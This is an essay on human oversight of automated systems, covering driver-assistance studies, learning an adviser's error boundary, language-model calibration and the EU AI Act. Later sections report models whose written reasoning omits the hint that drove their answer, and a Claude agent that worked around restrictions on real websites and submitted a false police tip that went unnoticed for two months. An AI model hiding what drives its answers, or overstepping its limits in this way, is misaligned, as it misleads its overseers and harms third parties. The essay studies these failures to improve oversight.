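A driver can remember a limit correctly and still not know when the car has reached it. The cruise control that Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, tested in a simulator could brake at no more than 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. Whether that is enough depends on the gap to the car in front and how fast it is closing. If the car in front is moving at a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is:

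braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the required deceleration is about 0.4 metres per second squared, which the system can easily manage. At 15 metres per second it is 3.75, which exceeds the system's limit of 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. If the gap is only 15 metres, the system reaches its limit at a closing speed of about 9 metres per second. No driver can do this calculation in traffic, so a driver who has learned the limit still doesn't know where the boundary is at a given moment.

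Seppelt and Lee used ecological interface design to create a dashboard display. A yellow shape moved and grew as the car approached the one in front, and fixed lines marked the limits of the system's braking. The instructions pointed out the lines and told drivers that the shape showed speed and distance. They did not explain what the lines meant or which quantities moved the shape, so drivers could see a boundary but had been told little about the reasons for it.

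Twenty-four people took part, some with the display and some without. In heavy traffic, the car in front sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and had no collisions, while those without it had five. In rain, the simulated radar failed to detect the car in front for up to five seconds at a time. The display did not reliably change how drivers braked in these conditions, perhaps partly because they mostly switched the system off in the rain and so experienced few failures. Rain is also a vaguer warning than brake lights, because it makes a failure more likely without showing when one will happen.

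The traffic result is good evidence that people can use a boundary that someone else draws for them. But each drive contained up to 44 failures, so these drivers had much more reason to watch the display than a driver whose car fails once a year.

### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied that harder case on a test track in Sweden. Seventy-six people supervised a car that seemed to steer and brake by itself, though a safety driver in the back seat helped simulate the automation. For 30 minutes it followed another car without trouble. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a car, and the automation did not respond.

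Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed with their eyes on the object.

According to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 16 of these people had read written instructions and the other 60 had received classroom training. The instructions told them to supervise continuously and gave examples of situations they would have to handle themselves, including objects in the lane. They also received reminders whenever they looked away from the road too long or too often. Requiring some of them to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

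These drivers had been told about the error boundary and could see that they had reached it. Yet 95 percent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all of them reported high trust that the automation would handle the object. Half an hour of faultless driving had apparently influenced them more than the warning. Having just crashed, they may have exaggerated how much they had relied on the car. They may also have assumed that the researchers on board wouldn't let them get hurt. Even so, the result suggests that hearing about a limit isn't always enough to make people act on it.

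In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental model of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. This conflicts with the Swedish finding less than it seems to, because Pipkorn and colleagues asked whether drivers trusted the automation to handle that particular object, which is close to asking what they thought its limits were.

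Many driver-assistance systems give little weight to stationary objects because they would otherwise brake for road signs and parked cars. A driver who knew this might have found it easier to believe that a car could drive perfectly for half an hour and then run into a garbage bag. But neither Swedish paper compares drivers who knew the reason for a limit with drivers who knew only the limit. Victor and colleagues conclude instead that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that it is only assisting.

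### Learning where an adviser goes wrong

People can also learn a boundary from experience, if it is simple enough. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game about an assembly line. A program called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not, and the player either accepted the label or pressed a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and using the button earned nothing. The researchers chose at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could only learn when to distrust Marvin.

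Marvin was wrong about small circles, and one player's record shows that the player learned this in stages. After losing money, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles, and later on small blue ones. The player started to treat all small circles as suspect only after making a mistake on another red one, and made far fewer mistakes after round 45 than before.

Players earned more when the rule describing all of Marvin's errors used one combination of features, such as "red and square", than when it used two. They generally earned less when objects had more features to consider. How cleanly the rule separated Marvin's correct answers from its errors also mattered. Players' choices improved steadily when Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, though not on all of them. In another version, where Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule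 and 15 percent of those that didn't, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to 50 percent.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right 85 percent of the time, accepting its label earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it is always right, so players who stopped relying on Marvin lost very little. Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter of the players, so their results probably overstate how well people learn.

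The link between small circles and errors was arbitrary, so this game shows that people can learn when a system fails without knowing why. But the players learned the outcome of every choice immediately and could make many mistakes without serious harm. A doctor may wait a month to find out whether a prediction was right, and a driver may be killed by the first mistake.

### A more accurate system and a worse team

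The cases in which a system fails also change when developers release a new version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has worked with a program for a year and learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. An update could make the program more accurate overall but introduce errors on those patients.

In the earlier example, the old version got 90 cases right, and a person who took over the other 10 brought the total to 98. Suppose the new version gets 94 right, but its six errors are all in cases the old one got right. The person still takes over the same 10 cases and gets eight right, while the system gets 84 of the other 90 right. The total is 92, six fewer than before, even though the system has improved. If the person knew the new boundary and took over those six cases instead, with the same success rate, the total would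 be just under 99.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 84 out of 90, or 93 percent. Developers can train for compatibility by penalizing new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it doesn't benefit users who never learned when the old version failed.

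Knowledge of why a system succeeds or fails can also become outdated when the system is updated. A doctor who knew that the old version performed well on elderly patients because its training data included many of them would have a reason to ask what data the new version used. But someone would still have to test the new version to find out how well it performs on those patients.

### When an explanation backfires

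*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that found what the title states. The finding extends the case for disclosing weaknesses from single decisions to work in which the situation keeps changing. But an explanation of a weakness can cover both where a system fails and why, so the main result doesn't show which of the two people need.

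Seppelt and Lee cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues as showing that people relied on an automated aid more appropriately if they knew why it could fail. But in their own summary, Dzindolet and colleagues say that knowing the reason made people trust and use the aid more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. Knowing why an aid errs can make its errors seem like understandable exceptions.

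*From Use to Oversight* compares the two kinds of knowledge more directly. Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Beforehand, some read a description of what the assistant does, and others read a description of how it works. Those who read how it works understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

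This is a small study of a low-stakes task, but the result makes sense. Unlike the explanation of Kieras and Bovair's control panel, an account of how a program generates text doesn't help people work out what to do, because it doesn't show which suggestions contain mistakes. The writers who had learned how the assistant worked may simply have felt they could rely on it.

Telling people about the case can be more useful than telling them about the system. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, had 90 people decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a simulated AI. Some groups could see the weather, the positions of satellites and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed flight path. People who had seen the conditions agreed with the AI more often before they knew its answer, and changed their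 minds less often after hearing it. They had learned nothing about how the AI worked. However, the AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught its errors.

### Can people predict where a language model will fail?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, have roughly the kind of error boundaries that Bansal and colleagues' experiments suggest are hard to learn. The input can be any text, so users have no short list of features to watch. The same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, and developers replace the models every few months. A model may also solve a problem that most experts can't and then fail at something a child could do, so a user can't judge its limits by those of a clever colleague.

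Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their judgments improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence. Newer models make fewer errors than the ones in this study, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier to predict. A user sees on average one error in every ten answers at 90 percent accuracy and one in every 200 at 99.5 percent, and so has fewer errors to learn from.

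Users may not know whether a tool helped them, even after they finish the task. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites an experiment by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The misjudgement is more worrying, because people who misread their results this badly will have trouble learning from them.

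The same article reports that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse in safety-critical work. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the article recommends testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Such tests would measure whether people can find the boundary, which testing the algorithm alone can't do.

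### Does the displayed reasoning show what drives the answer?

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A supervisor who could rely on it would get the "why" for each case without studying the system. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervisors can safely rely on it. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, and an accurate account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

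Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current ones may differ. The experiment also used questions that a model could answer without much reasoning. When a model can't do a long calculation without writing it down, the written steps are more likely to show what led to the result. But a supervisor who reads a sensible-looking argument can't tell from the text alone whether it shows what led to the result. Operators at Three Mile Island likewise couldn't tell from the relief-valve light whether the valve had closed, because the light only tracked the signal sent to the valve.

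There is also too much reasoning for a person to read. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, discuss AI that investigates possible cyberattacks and writes out its reasoning for a human analyst. They cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. Reading the reasoning for every alert would take about 75 hours at one minute each. Conklin and colleagues propose that the software choose how closely a person checks each case. It would handle most cases alone. For the others, the person might read only the riskiest step, read the whole chain or pass the case to someone else. People would also review a regular sample of the cases the software handled alone, to stay in practice and catch sorting mistakes.

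Nobody has tested this system yet. It also brings back the original problem, because software that decides which cases a human should check needs a good estimate of its own error boundary. The regular sample is probably the most valuable part of the design, since it can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

The discussion so far has assumed that the supervisor sees the case, but that may not be true with AI agents, which take actions by themselves. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that during tests and internal work its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet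 access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of the incidents, in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable".

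Anthropic's staff know more than almost anyone about how Claude works and where it goes wrong, but that knowledge did not help during those two months because nobody was looking at what the model had done. A person judging advice can reject it before anything happens, but an agent's mistake may already be on somebody else's website by the time a person could see it. The supervisor therefore has to watch actions as they happen or block the risky ones in advance.

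Missed failures also distort what people learn about when a system fails. Suppose an agent takes an unwanted action in 10 of 1,000 tasks and its supervisors notice four. They will estimate its failure rate at 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent. Worse, the six they missed are likely to be the kinds that are hardest to see, so the supervisors will think the agent is safe in the very situations they ought to check.

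### Situations with no record

The most serious objection to relying only on knowing when a system fails is that people learn this from past failures, so it may not help them in new situations. A driver who has found that cruise control fails in heavy rain can't tell from that alone whether it will also fail in light snow, or on a dry day with slush frozen to the front of the car. Knowing that water weakens the radar signal would give the driver good reason to be suspicious of the slush.

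A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a system has handled 300 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because a system with that rate would handle 300 cases without failing about one time in 20. Even that limit holds only if future cases resemble past ones. The drivers on the Swedish track saw the system perform perfectly for 30 minutes, but this gave them no evidence of how it would handle stationary objects.

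Knowing how a system works sometimes lets people predict where it will fail before they have seen it make an error. For example, someone who knows that a language model learned from text collected up to a certain date, and that it has no search tool, can predict that it will be unreliable about last week's news.

Those who think it is enough to know when a system fails can reply that few causes are as helpful as this one. Even developers often can't say why a language model fails on one question but not on a similar one, so they have no useful explanation to pass on. The writing-assistant study suggests that explaining in general terms how a system works may do more harm than good. It might be better for engineers to study the causes, look and test for new kinds of failure, and give supervisors the resulting list of limits.

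That division of labour works if the engineers find the failures first and the list reaches the supervisors in time. The warnings after Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Where a supervisor may have to act on something no engineer has tested, a few causes seem worth teaching, namely those that let the supervisor work out a limit, as with the radar and the water. A supervisor who can safely stop the system whenever a case looks unfamiliar needs to know fewer causes, but still has to recognise unfamiliar cases.

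### What European law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act takes a position on this question. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
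- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop

The first item nearly requires overseers to know the error boundary. The list doesn't require them to understand what causes the system's limitations, though interpreting an output correctly may sometimes depend on that understanding. The law also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and stop it, and the false police tip shows why this matters.

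Article 14 doesn't specify how a provider should show that overseers understand the limitations. A training certificate would be poor evidence, since the drivers who hit the garbage bag had been through the training. More convincing evidence would come from mixing known errors into ordinary work and counting how many the overseers catch, and how often they overrule the system when it is right. Providers have some time to prepare such tests. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postpones these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.
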